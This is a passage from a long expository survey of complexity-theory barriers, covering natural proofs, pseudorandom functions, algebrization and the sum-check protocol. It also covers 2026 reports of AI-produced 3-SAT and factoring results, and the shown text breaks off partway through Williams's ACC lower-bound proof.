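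For submodular measures, the lemma leads to a barrier that needs no assumption. A measure μ is submodular if μ(f OR g) + μ(f AND g) is at most μ(f) + μ(g). Many existing approaches to formula size use such measures. Razborov proved that a submodular measure never exceeds a constant times n for any function. The average of μ over random functions rises by at most 1 with each new variable, and by the lemma no function can lie far above the average. So these measures can't give even a superlinear bound.

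### Why a natural property would break pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function generator is an efficient algorithm f(k, x) that takes a secret key k and an n-bit input x and outputs one bit. Fixing the key gives a function f_k. If the key has n³ bits and n is 20, there are at most 2^8,000 of these functions, out of 2^1,048,576 functions on 20 bits, so almost no functions have this form. The generator is secure if no feasible test can distinguish f_k, for a random key, from a truly random function. In Arora and Barak's version, the test may read the entire truth table and run for 2^(O(n)) time, and its probability of accepting must differ by less than 2^(−n²) between the two cases. The time limit is essential because a test with enough time could try every key.

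The Razborov–Rudich proof is now short.

1. Suppose that Φ is a natural property useful against P/poly, and let f be a secure generator.
2. For each key k, build the bits of k into the circuit for f as constants. The result is a polynomial-size circuit for f_k. Since Φ is useful, f_k does not have Φ once n is large enough.
3. Since Φ is large, a truly random function has Φ with a probability of at least 2^(−n).
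4. Since Φ is constructive, a computer can test for it in 2^(O(n)) time.
5. This test never accepts f_k and accepts a random function with a probability of at least 2^(−n), which is greater than 2^(−n²). So the generator was not secure, which contradicts step 1.

If secure generators exist, then no natural property is useful against P/poly, so no natural proof can show that satisfiability or any other problem needs superpolynomial circuits. A natural proof that a problem is this hard would also supply an algorithm for breaking the generators.

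Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build f from a generator that stretches a random m-bit string into 2m bits that look random. The function f stretches an m-bit key and keeps the left half if the first bit of x is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then stretches that half and uses the second bit of x to choose again. After n rounds, it outputs one bit of what remains. A test that distinguishes the whole truth table from random must also distinguish the output of at least one of the roughly 2^n stretching steps from random, with an advantage smaller by a factor of about 2^n, so the generator must be secure even against advantages that small.

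The stretching device must therefore prevent any test running in 2^(O(n)) time from gaining even a tiny advantage, while m stays polynomial in n. This is possible if there is a one-way permutation (easy to compute, hard to invert) and a fixed ε > 0 such that every algorithm running in 2^(m^ε) time inverts it on m-bit inputs with probability below 2^(−m^ε). Choosing m = n^(2/ε) makes m^ε equal to n², which is enough. Ordinary cryptographic security, which only rules out polynomial-time attacks, is too weak. If the best attack took m^(log m) steps, m would have to be around 2^(√n) for the attack to need 2^n steps, and f_k would no longer have polynomial-size circuits. Razborov and Rudich also let the test be a family of circuits instead of a program, so their version assumes hardness against circuits too.

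Arora and Barak name factoring and the discrete logarithm as the leading candidates. A natural property useful against P/poly would solve both in less than 2^(n^ε) time for every ε > 0.

Timothy Chow, replying to Lipton, used the same construction to work out where the barrier begins. If circuits of size n^c can compute generators that withstand 2^(n^ε) time, then no natural proof can give a lower bound of n^e for any e above 1 + c/ε. This is because the key has about n^(1/ε) bits, so each stretch takes a circuit of size about n^(c/ε), and there are n stretches. With c = 2 and ε = 1/2, the barrier begins at n⁵, and a natural proof of an n² bound would be consistent with the cryptography. Avi Wigderson had suggested that the barrier might extend down to every superlinear bound, but Chow couldn't see how to prove it. So the theorem explains why nobody has a natural proof of a superpolynomial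 bound, but not why the record for general circuits is about 3n.

The theorem explains the lack of progress at the other end of the table much better. Candidate pseudorandom functions exist even in TC⁰, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with gates that take a majority vote. After 1987, an obvious next step was to prove lower bounds for Håstad's circuits with majority gates added, but natural proofs probably can't do this.

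### The discrete logarithm

For one problem, the discrete logarithm, Razborov and Rudich's paper proves unconditionally that no natural proof can show that the problem needs circuits of size 2^(n^ε). Arora and Barak credit this result to Wigderson. The discrete logarithm of y, for a prime p and a base g, is the exponent x for which g^x leaves remainder y when divided by p.

If the discrete logarithm has smaller circuits, the claim is false and has no correct proof. If it does need circuits of that size, then it is hard on its worst inputs, and for this problem the worst inputs are no harder than typical ones. One can find the logarithm of y by choosing a random r, multiplying y by g^r, finding the logarithm of the product and subtracting r. For example, with p = 11, g = 2, y = 9 and r = 7, 2⁷ = 128 leaves remainder 7, and 9 × 7 = 63 leaves remainder 8. The logarithm of 8 is 3, and 3 − 7 =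 −4, which equals 6 because exponents count modulo 10. As a check, 2⁶ = 64 leaves remainder 9. An algorithm that solves typical cases would therefore solve all of them, so the discrete logarithm is also hard on typical inputs. It then yields secure pseudorandom functions, and by the theorem no natural property is useful against P/poly.

### Can a proof avoid being natural?

The clique bound is the main success that nobody has fit into the definition. Its method is constructive but applies only to monotone functions, whose output never changes from 1 to 0 when an input changes from 0 to 1. A random function is not monotone, and Arora and Barak note that nobody has found a good definition of a random monotone function.

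Lipton asked whether lower bounds for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, could get round the barrier. For any function f of x₁, …, xₙ, he adds inputs y₁, …, yₙ and defines a new function L(f). It is 1 if some pair xᵢ, yᵢ are both 1. Otherwise, it is 0 if some pair are both 0, and it equals f(x) if every yᵢ is the opposite of xᵢ. L(f) is always monotone. A circuit for L(f) can use yᵢ wherever f's circuit uses NOT xᵢ, so the smallest monotone circuit for L(f) has at most 4n more gates than the smallest ordinary circuit for f (with NOT gates only at the inputs, and not counted). A strong enough monotone bound for L(satisfiability) would therefore prove P ≠ NP. Lipton thought the barrier might not apply because L(f), unlike a random function, is 1 on almost all inputs.

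That seems too hopeful. A computer can write out the table of L(f) from the table of f in 2^(O(n)) time. So if a monotone method comes with a constructive test, and L(f) passes that test for a reasonable share of random functions f, then "L(f) passes" is a natural property of f. To avoid this, the method would have to work for L(satisfiability) but fail for L(f) when f is random. One of Lipton's readers also commented that the known monotone arguments don't work for any function of the form L(f), though this is still better than having no argument for any function.

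More broadly, Lipton doubted whether such theorems should discourage anyone. He tells a story, which he doesn't vouch for, that someone asked Paul Cohen whether he had worried about an impossibility theorem close to his work on the continuum hypothesis, and Cohen asked what result they meant. One reader replied that natural proofs describe the lower bound proofs found so far, with the known exceptions of monotone bounds, diagonalization, and the detailed case analysis behind bounds like 3n. None of these exceptions looks promising for satisfiability. Diagonalization, for example, produces one particular hard function and so need not meet the largeness condition, but the obvious attempts to use it run into the relativization barrier.

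A proof could avoid Razborov and Rudich's barrier by giving up either constructivity or largeness, and Sanjeev Arora hoped to give up constructivity. He admitted in the 2007 draft that he and others had hardly ever worked on circuit lower bounds after Razborov and Rudich, which he had come to think was an overreaction. His example was László Lovász's proof of how many colours a Kneser graph needs if neighbouring vertices must have different colours. Bounding this number from below is coNP-complete for graphs in general, and the only general algorithm anyone has extracted from Lovász's proof needs polynomial memory and possibly exponential time. But Kneser graphs are highly symmetrical, and the proof is not very complicated.

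Ryan Williams, who had proved a lower bound in 2010 that avoids the barrier, argued in *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization* (2013) that constructivity is unavoidable. This is easy to see for satisfiability, because a computer can write out its truth table on n-bit inputs in 2^(O(n)) time by brute force and compare it with any other table. So if satisfiability has no small circuits, then "being satisfiability" is a constructive and useful property, though not a large one, since only one function has it. Williams proved a similar equivalence for NEXP, the class of problems with certificates of exponential length, where writing out the table may take too long. For every typical circuit class C, some problem in NEXP lies outside C exactly when a polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish some function from all the functions in C. This doesn't quite refute Arora, since a constructive property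 may exist without being used in the proof that people find. But it means that largeness is the condition a successful proof must violate.

Chow found that a property can avoid the natural proofs barrier by violating one of its conditions only slightly. In *Almost-natural proofs*, he made the same assumption as Razborov and Rudich and constructed a property, "discrimination", that is useful against P/poly and takes almost linear time to check. It fails only the largeness condition, because it holds for one function in 2^(q(n)), where q grows slightly faster than any polynomial, instead of one in 2^n. However, his proof that the property is useful relies on the assumption, so it doesn't prove P ≠ NP.

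The barrier has also had a constructive use. In 2016 Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova showed how to turn natural properties into learning algorithms. Such an algorithm can query an unknown function f at any input and must produce a circuit that agrees with f on almost all inputs. It uses f to build many functions that would have small circuits if f did. The natural property rejects all of these but accepts many random functions, and this difference lets the algorithm predict values of f that it hasn't queried. Applied to the Razborov–Smolensky property, the method learns constant-depth circuits with modulo-p gates in quasi-polynomial time, which no one had done before. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes Carmosino's move into meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine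 the difficulty of computational problems.

### Does the cryptographic assumption still hold?

Nobody has proved that a one-way function exists. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains that cryptographers trust the functions in use because they have survived attacks. It also mentions that Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) called the Vigenère cipher unbreakable in 1868, five years after a German officer had published a way to break it. Several of the problems involved were in the news in October and November 2026.

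The 3-SAT algorithms came first. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, cite two preprints: OpenAI's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, announced on 26 October, and one by Anthropic dated the same day. For formulas with n variables, both algorithms run in time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is barely enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would not fall to half of n until n = 2^256. For large n, it is still larger than n^0.99, or any other power n^c with c < 1. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) likewise notes that the algorithms do not save a fixed power.

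The natural proofs theorem assumes only that some problem takes 2^(n^ε) time for some ε > 0, however small, so these algorithms do not contradict it. An attacker could encode the search for an m-bit key as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would need at least about m variables and usually far more. Even with m log m variables, the attacker would gain nothing over trying every key. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes the same problem for certain graph problems, where the natural encodings are that large and the new bounds are no longer subexponential.

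Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt (1990), which rules out algorithms running in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time on formulas of length L for every ε > 0. The theorem might still apply even if this hypothesis were false. If an attack on an m-bit key gives a formula of length m^b, an algorithm running in 2^(L^α) time takes 2^(m^(bα)), so the theorem's assumption could still hold with a smaller ε. The assumption would fail if satisfiability had 2^(L^α)-time algorithms for every α > 0, because they could invert any efficiently computed function in less than 2^(m^ε) time for every ε.

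Some evidence suggests that refining Anthropic's method won't get that far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) defines a class of algorithms that contains Anthropic's algorithm and proves that one natural subclass can never reach a running time of 2^(n^(1−c)). OpenAI's algorithm lies outside the class. The paper is a single-author preprint written with Claude models. It also estimates that Anthropic's bound for general 3-SAT, after the paper's improvements, beats the best earlier algorithms only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

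The two proofs have not had the same scrutiny as an ordinary breakthrough. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean file verifies a slightly weaker bound than the paper states, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* says that Williams is helping to organise an independent review with Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that Williams asked OpenAI early on whether the result affected encryption, and the company told him it had checked and was reasonably sure it did not.

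Factoring is closer to the theorem, since Razborov and Rudich's assumption would follow from its hardness. On 25 November Google published a paper produced by Cogentic, a system of AI agents built on Gemini 4. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that it claims a proved expected running time of L_N[1/3, 105], where the best proved bound, by Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance in 1992, was L_N[1/2, 1]. Here L_N[a, c] stands for roughly

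exp(c · (ln N)^a · (ln ln N)^(1−a)).

For an n-bit number, the exponent in the new bound grows like n^(1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. If the proof is right, factoring cannot provide the hardness the theorem needs for any ε above 1/3. Cryptographers already had no reason to expect a larger ε, because the general number field sieve, the standard method for large numbers, appeared to run that fast, although nobody could prove it. An ε of 0.3 is still possible. The constant 105 makes the new guarantee useless in practice. Ignoring lower-order terms, the new bound improves on the 1992 bound only for numbers of more than about 60 trillion bits, while common RSA keys have 2,048. When Exame reported on the paper, Google had not yet released the Lean files.

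The other published results are less relevant. *Improved deterministic integer factorization by quadratic-image sieving* (2026) improves the best bound for factoring without random choices, but the running time is still close to N^(1/5), which is 2^(n/5) for an n-bit number. Google DeepMind's agents made an attack on certain 1,024-bit RSA signatures 1,600 times faster, according to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), but a constant-factor speedup does not affect a theorem about growth rates.

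The remaining claim, that OpenAI, Anthropic or both could factor in polynomial time, is a rumour. Aaronson wrote in a comment on his blog on 24 November that he had heard many rumours to this effect. The Russian site iXBT reports in *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) that he later struck the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. Infobae reports that he added that what he considers almost certain falls well short of a fast factoring method. On 27 November he wrote that he had specific information about a forthcoming advance in theoretical cryptanalysis that would not endanger deployed systems. Neither company has published a polynomial-time factoring algorithm.

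A fast factoring algorithm could have quite different consequences for security and for the theorem. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of an algorithm that takes n^10 steps, which would need about 41 million years for a 2,048-bit key at 10^18 operations per second. RSA would be safe from that algorithm, but the theorem could no longer rest on the hardness of factoring, because it concerns only growth rates. It could rest on another problem instead. For instance, cryptographers have built pseudorandom functions from lattice problems, which a fast factoring algorithm would not necessarily solve. Williams's 2013 paper also shows that the absence of natural properties is equivalent to a statement about removing randomness from algorithms. Strong pseudorandom functions imply that statement, but it could hold even if they don't exist.

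## Why did algebraic methods not remove the obstacle?

Relativizing proofs treat a program or a formula as a black box, but around 1990 complexity theorists began to use arithmetization, which makes use of the formula's structure. It replaces a Boolean formula with a polynomial that agrees with it on inputs 0 and 1 but also has values at other numbers. Arithmetization led to IP = PSPACE, which does not relativize. Diagonalization avoids the natural proofs barrier, so a proof that combines the two techniques can avoid both barriers, and from 1998 several proofs did. Aaronson and Wigderson (2008), in *Algebrization*, found a third barrier that prevents the combination from resolving P versus NP.

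### Arithmetization and the sum-check protocol

The translation needs only a few rules, which *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) lists. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. NOT f becomes 1 − f, f AND g becomes the product fg, and f OR g becomes f + g − fg. The formula "x or y" therefore becomes

p(x, y) = x + y − xy.

The polynomial x + y − xy represents the formula "x or y". Its values at the four 0/1 inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 3, the number of satisfying assignments. At (5, 3) its value is −7. Values at such inputs have no logical meaning, but they are useful for catching errors because two different polynomials of low degree differ almost everywhere, whereas two Boolean formulas can differ on a single assignment out of 2^n.

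The sum-check protocol uses this fact to let a prover convince a verifier of the sum without the verifier adding up all the terms. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, say 101.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 3 and sends the polynomial p(X, 0) + p(X, 1), which is X + 1.
2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 have the right sum: 1 + 2 = 3. It then picks a random number, say 5, and computes 5 + 1 = 6.
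3. The prover must now show that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = 6. It sends p(5, X), which is 5 − 4X.
4. The verifier checks that 5 + 1 = 6, picks another random number, say 3, and computes 5 − 12 = −7.
5. The verifier evaluates x + y − xy at (5, 3) for itself, also gets −7, and accepts.

With two variables this saves no work. With 20 variables there are 1,048,576 assignments, but the protocol takes only 20 rounds and one evaluation of p.

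Suppose the prover falsely claims a sum of 4. It must send a line whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 4, such as 2X + 1. This line meets the true one, X + 1, only at X = 0, so unless the verifier picks 0, the prover must defend another false claim. If the verifier picks 5, for instance, the prover must show that the next sum is 11, when it is really 6. If the claim is still false at the last step, the verifier detects this by computing the value itself. The verifier therefore accepts the false sum with probability at most 2/101.

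*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof of a general bound, n·d/|F|, for a polynomial with n variables and degree d over a field with |F| elements. The bound is slightly looser here, since x + y − xy has degree 2. The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Otherwise the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals X + 1 everywhere except at 0, where it is 2 instead of 1. Its values at 0 and 1 sum to 4, and the verifier would detect the error only if it picked 0.

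### From sums to PSPACE

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan used this protocol to let a prover show that a formula has no satisfying assignment, meaning that the sum is 0. The prime must exceed 2^n so that a positive count cannot equal 0 modulo the prime. Nobody knows of short certificates for this in general, so the prover can show through conversation what it apparently can't show with a short written certificate.

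To reach all of PSPACE, the protocol has to handle formulas with alternating quantifiers. If a and b are the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1, "for every x" becomes ab and "there is an x" becomes a + b − ab. The verifier then removes the quantifiers one by one, much as it removed the sums. But each quantifier can double the degree, so after 30 of them the degree could exceed a billion, and the prover could not write the polynomial down. Adi Shamir's 1990 protocol, which *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) describes as sum-check applied recursively, needs extra steps to keep the degree low. One way to do this is to replace every higher power of a variable with the variable itself, since x² = x when x is 0 or 1.

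This shows that PSPACE ⊆ IP. The other direction is easier because a machine with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation, one at a time, and compute the best prover's chance of success.

The proof breaks down for an arbitrary oracle A at the verifier's very last step. If the formula contains a gate that queries A, the verifier may need the value of A at (5, 3), but an oracle answers questions only about strings of 0s and 1s. There is a polynomial of degree 1 in each variable that agrees with A on those strings, and its value at (5, 3) is

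8·A(00) − 12·A(01) − 10·A(10) + 15·A(11).

For strings of length n, such a sum has 2^n terms. The verifier doesn't have time to add them up and can't assume the prover's total is correct.

### What it means to algebrize

Aaronson and Wigderson supply the missing value. An extension Ã of an oracle A contains a polynomial for every input length and every finite field. Each polynomial agrees with A on strings of 0s and 1s, and its degree in each variable stays below a fixed constant. If A is "x or y", a query to Ã about (5, 3) might return −7. They then define algebrization separately for two kinds of statement:

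- An inclusion C ⊆ D algebrizes if C^A ⊆ D^Ã for every oracle A and every extension Ã.
- A separation C ⊄ D algebrizes if C^Ã ⊄ D^A for every oracle A and every extension Ã.

For both inclusions and separations, only the class that makes the statement easier to satisfy gets access to the extension Ã of the oracle A, so every relativizing result also algebrizes. This asymmetry is partly necessary, because Aaronson and Wigderson could not prove that PSPACE^Ã = IP^Ã for every extension.

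PSPACE^A ⊆ IP^Ã holds when Ã is a low-degree extension of the oracle A, as the definition of algebrization requires. Shamir's protocol changes only in the last step, where the verifier queries Ã because it could not finish with A alone. The extension's low degree is essential. A formula of size L with oracle gates has degree at most L² times that of the extension, so a prime of moderate length keeps the error small. (The PSPACE machine may make only queries of polynomial length, since the verifier has no time to write longer ones.) The circuit lower bounds that combine arithmetization with diagonalization also algebrize, because an interactive proof is their only non-relativizing ingredient.

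### Two oracles for P versus NP

Ruling out an algebrizing proof that P ≠ NP requires an oracle A and a low-degree extension Ã of A such that NP^Ã ⊆ P^A. Any PSPACE-complete problem works as A, as it did in Baker, Gill and Solovay's proof. Let Ã be the extension of degree 1 in each variable. A machine can compute the values of Ã in polynomial space by adding up the 2^n terms one at a time, so it can also simulate an NP machine that queries Ã in polynomial space. Therefore NP^Ã ⊆ PSPACE = P^A.

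Ruling out an algebrizing proof that P = NP takes more work. The problem is again to decide whether A contains a string of length n, and the oracle is still built in stages. But each machine can now query a polynomial at any point, and one such query can sometimes reveal what would otherwise take 2^n queries to A. Ali Juma, Valentine Kabanets, Charles Rackoff and Amir Shpilka noticed that if the extension has degree 1 in each variable, its value at (1/2, …, 1/2), multiplied by 2^n, is the number of strings of length n in A. For "x or y", the value is 3/4, and 4 × 3/4 = 3. (Halves make sense modulo any odd prime.)

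Aaronson and Wigderson therefore allow degree 2. Suppose that n = 2 and that a machine queries Ã at (5, 3) and gets 0. The zero polynomial fits this answer, but so does

xy · (1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)/8).

This polynomial vanishes at (5, 3), because (1 − 5)(1 − 3) = 8. It is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three 0/1 points. The machine can't distinguish an empty A from one that contains the string 11.

The general argument works the same way. A polynomial of degree 1 in each variable has 2^n coefficients, and t queries impose only t linear equations on them. Some such polynomial therefore vanishes at every queried point and equals 1 at at least 2^n − t of the 0/1 points. For any such point w, we can multiply this polynomial by the one that is 1 at w and 0 at every other 0/1 point. The product puts only w into A and changes none of the answers the machine received. This leaves as many choices of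 w as the construction without polynomials did. So NP^A ⊄ P^Ã, and no algebrizing proof can show that P = NP.

A randomized machine does no better, apart from constant factors. So no one can solve satisfiability quickly by arithmetizing the formula and then treating the result as an arbitrary low-degree polynomial. This limit depends on the polynomial being arbitrary. If an algorithm uses the fact that the polynomial came from a short formula, a modest number of random queries is enough to identify the formula, up to formulas with the same polynomial. Each query rules out at least half of the remaining candidates with high probability, so a formula described by 1,000 bits needs about 1,000 queries, though working out which candidate survives may take exponential time. Existing arithmetization proofs use a formula's small size only to evaluate the polynomial, and Aaronson and Wigderson conclude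 that these proofs do not open the black box wide enough.

"Algebrization: A New Barrier in Complexity Theory" also considers two more elaborate kinds of algebra. In the first, one arithmetizes a formula, reads the binary digits of the result as a new Boolean function, and arithmetizes that. Repeating this any fixed number of times still can't prove P ≠ NP, because the repeated extensions of a PSPACE-complete oracle can still be computed in PSPACE. For other problems, such as superpolynomial circuit lower bounds for NEXP, nobody knew whether even two rounds would be enough. The second kind replaces numbers with k-by-k matrices. This doesn't help much either, because a deterministic algorithm still needs on the order of 2^n/k² queries to find a string in the oracle.

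### Alice and Bob

Communication complexity is another way to prove that queries to a polynomial are of little use. It studies how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question when each holds half of the input. Suppose Alice knows A on all strings that begin with 0, and Bob knows it on all strings that begin with 1. If A is "x or y" and they want its extension at (5, 3), Alice computes her part of the sum above, −12, and sends it to Bob. He adds his part, −10 + 15 = 5, and gets −7.

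In this way, Alice and Bob can simulate any algorithm that queries the extension. Simulating each query takes about n·log|F| bits of communication, so an algorithm that makes few queries would give a short conversation. A lower bound on communication therefore implies a lower bound on queries. In the Disjointness problem, Alice and Bob each hold N bits and must decide whether both have a 1 in the same position. Even with randomness, they need to exchange on the order of N bits. Deciding whether A contains some string 0x together with its partner 1x therefore takes on the order of 2^n/(n·log|F|) queries.

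The method works for extensions of degree 1, where Juma and his colleagues' trick counts the strings in A but doesn't show whether any are partners. It also applies to quantum algorithms, for which Aaronson and Wigderson had no direct construction. However, the hard problem is less natural than asking whether A is empty.

### A dispute about the definition

A good definition of "algebrizing techniques" should include everything that follows from algebrizing theorems. Suppose someone uses algebrizing arguments to prove, for some class C, that C ⊆ NEXP and C ⊄ P/poly. Together these results imply NEXP ⊄ P/poly, which does not algebrize. The original definition allows this because the inclusion is about C^A and the separation is about C^Ã. Proving that NEXP ⊄ P/poly does not algebrize may therefore rule out fewer proofs than it appears to.

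This problem does not affect the barrier to proving P ≠ NP. When A is PSPACE-complete, a polynomial-time machine with access to A can answer queries to Ã, and one with access to Ã can answer queries to A. The two oracles are therefore interchangeable for classes such as P, NP and PSPACE, so algebrizing theorems about these classes, and whatever follows from them, all hold relative to a single oracle that makes P = NP. The problem does matter for NEXP. It also shows how narrow the definition is, since it covers only inclusions and separations and gives no test for whether a proof algebrizes.

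*An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova, 2009) avoids the problem by adding an axiom to Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani's axioms for relativizing proofs. Under the new axiom, Arithmetic Checkability, polynomials can check the certificates of every NP problem. More precisely, each NP problem has a low-degree polynomial f that a fast algorithm can evaluate, and the answer for x is "yes" exactly when f(x, y) ≠ 0 for some string y of 0s and 1s. The axiom holds for ordinary computers because one can arithmetize the formula that Cook's proof produces.

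Arora and his colleagues had already considered adding local checkability as an axiom, but this restricts the possible oracles so much that settling a question from the axioms is essentially as hard as settling it for ordinary machines. Arithmetic Checkability is weaker and allows arbitrarily powerful oracles. Fortnow had shown in 1994 how to build them. The construction starts with any oracle, adds the binary digits of its extension, then adds the digits of the resulting oracle's extension, and continues indefinitely.

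The axioms prove IP = PSPACE but leave P versus NP undecided, and combining results derived from them cannot settle it either. They also cannot prove NEXP = MIP, a known theorem about verifiers that question several provers separately. The original proof of that theorem is algebraic, so the axioms miss part of what they were meant to capture. Impagliazzo and colleagues recover only a version in which NEXP machines are limited to queries of polynomial length.

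In *Affine Relativization*, Barış Aydınlıoğlu and Eric Bach give every class in a statement the same oracle, the degree-1 extension of some language over fields of size 2^k. A statement relativizes affinely if it holds for every such oracle, so the definition applies to any statement and is closed under deduction. They prove that everything Aaronson and Wigderson classified as algebrizing has an affinely relativizing proof, and that nothing they placed out of reach for non-quantum computation has one. For NEXP = MIP, Aydınlıoğlu and Bach insert another class between NEXP and MIP and derive only the step from that class to MIP, which they consider the theorem's real content. This seems reasonable, but it requires reinterpreting the theorem to fit the definition.

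All three approaches imply that the proof techniques they formalize cannot settle P versus NP, so the dispute is mainly about how much else the barrier covers. In 2008, Aaronson and Wigderson suggested that arithmetization might still prove P^NP ⊆ PP, where PP contains the problems that a randomized polynomial-time machine answers correctly with probability above 1/2. *Affine Relativization* shows that no affinely relativizing proof can establish this inclusion.

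### Missing strings

*New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (Chen, Hu and Ren, 2025) extends the barrier to several exponential-time classes. It starts from the problem of finding a string that is not on a given list. The truth tables of all small circuits form one such list, and any string missing from it is the truth table of a hard function.

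If Alice and Bob each hold part of the list, this problem is too easy to give a useful lower bound, because they can count how many of their strings come before any given string in alphabetical order and use binary search to find a gap. Chen and colleagues therefore ask for a string s that differs from every x XOR y, where x is on Alice's list, y is on Bob's, and XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. With 1,000 strings each, of length 40, there are at most a million forbidden strings among more than a trillion. A random guess is almost certainly right, but Alice and Bob can't check it with little communication, because they would have to decide whether Alice's list has anything in common with the list of all s XOR y, which is a form of Disjointness. They also can't use little communication to agree on one answer that they would reach again if they started over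 with new random choices, which matters because a circuit lower bound needs a single, fixed hard function.

The new results concern classes with a time limit of 2^(O(n)). E is the class for deterministic machines, and BPE is the class for randomized ones. PostBPE is like BPE, except that a machine may set a test and count only the runs that pass it. In MA_E, a prover sends one message, and a randomized verifier checks it.

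| Class | What algebrizing proofs have shown | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| PostBPE, promise version | Superpolynomial circuits at infinitely many input lengths | More than linear size at every large input length |
| BPE | No superlinear bound | More than linear size, even at only infinitely many lengths |
| E and "robust" MA_E, taken together | Every bound safely below half-exponential | Any bound safely above half-exponential |

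(In the promise version, a machine needs to be right only on inputs that meet a stated condition.)

The PostBPE result is striking because a machine that can discard runs is so powerful. It can solve any NP problem by guessing a certificate and discarding the run if the certificate is wrong, while keeping a tiny chance of answering "no" in case none exists. PostBPE contains MA_E, and the barrier also covers the promise version of MA_E. Extending the known lower bound for MA_E from infinitely many input lengths to all large ones therefore requires a non-algebrizing argument, at least for promise problems.

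For BPE, Aaronson and Wigderson already had a similar barrier, but they needed an extension of degree 2. The 2025 version uses degree 1, so it also excludes affinely relativizing proofs. Its proof has to handle arguments by cases, in which one function must be hard if another is easy. These arguments can succeed even when each attempt would fail on its own. For example, two prisoners might each wear a 0 or a 1 that only the other can see. If one guesses that the numbers match and the other guesses that they differ, exactly one will be right. Chen and colleagues let many protocols see one another's inputs in this way and prove that there are still inputs on which all of them fail.

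A function h is half-exponential if h(h(n)) is about 2^n. It grows faster than n^(log n) but more slowly than 2^(√n). The 1998 lower bound for MA_E stops just below this rate. The new barrier may explain why, but only for E and for robust machines, which never compute an easy function under any oracle for which they satisfy the definition of MA. The hard problem in the 1998 proof always belongs to E or to robust MA_E. Whether algebrizing methods could do better with the rest of MA_E is open. A second suggestion from 2008 was that arithmetization might prove that MA, the polynomial-time version, has no circuits of size n^k for any fixed k. Chen and colleagues report no progress on such a proof and leave open whether an algebrization barrier rules one out.

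## How have lower bounds been proved in spite of the barriers?

In 1998 Harry Buhrman, Lance Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf combined arithmetization with diagonalization in a proof that avoids both the relativization and natural proofs barriers.

### The 1998 proof

They proved that some problem in MA_EXP has no polynomial-size circuits. MA_EXP is the version of MA in which the prover's message and the verifier's running time may be exponential.

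1. Suppose that every problem in MA_EXP has polynomial-size circuits. MA_EXP contains PSPACE, so every problem in PSPACE has them too.
2. By IP = PSPACE, a prover can convince a verifier of any "yes" answer to a PSPACE problem by replying to questions. A machine with polynomial memory can work out the best replies, so by step 1 a small circuit can produce them.
3. The prover can therefore send this circuit as its only message, and the verifier can put its questions to the circuit. A false circuit does no better than a lying prover. So PSPACE = MA.
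4. The same equality holds one exponential higher. If we pad each input with exponentially many zeros, exponential memory becomes polynomial in the length of the input. So EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, equals MA_EXP.
5. A machine with exponential memory can go through the truth tables for n-bit inputs in order and stop at the first one that no circuit with n^(log n) gates computes. EXPSPACE therefore contains a problem without polynomial-size circuits. By step 4 so does MA_EXP, which contradicts step 1.

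Step 2 fails with an oracle, and step 5 is a diagonalization that produces a single function. Buhrman and his coauthors also constructed an oracle relative to which the theorem is false, so it has no relativizing proof. The proof does algebrize, however.

The same argument limits how large a bound the method can prove. Suppose we want a lower bound of h(n) gates. Finding a function that needs h(n) gates takes roughly h(n) memory, so we pad its inputs to length h(n). The prover's circuit for inputs of that length may have h(h(n)) gates, and a verifier with about 2^n steps must read all of them. So h(h(n)) can't be much larger than 2^n, which is the half-exponential limit.

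### Williams's proof for ACC

ACC is the class of problems solved by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that count modulo a fixed whole number m. Razborov and Smolensky's method works when m is a prime but fails when m is 6. For more than twenty years afterwards, nobody could even rule out that every problem in NEXP had polynomial-size, depth-3 circuits made only of gates that count modulo 6. Ryan Williams ruled this out in 2010 by proving that NEXP is not contained in ACC.

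He assumed small circuits and derived an impossibly fast algorithm.

1. Suppose that every problem in NEXP has ACC circuits. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson had shown in 2002 that if NEXP has polynomial-size circuits, every "yes" instance has a certificate that a small circuit can describe: given i, the circuit outputs the certificate's i-th bit. Under the assumption, an ACC circuit can do this.
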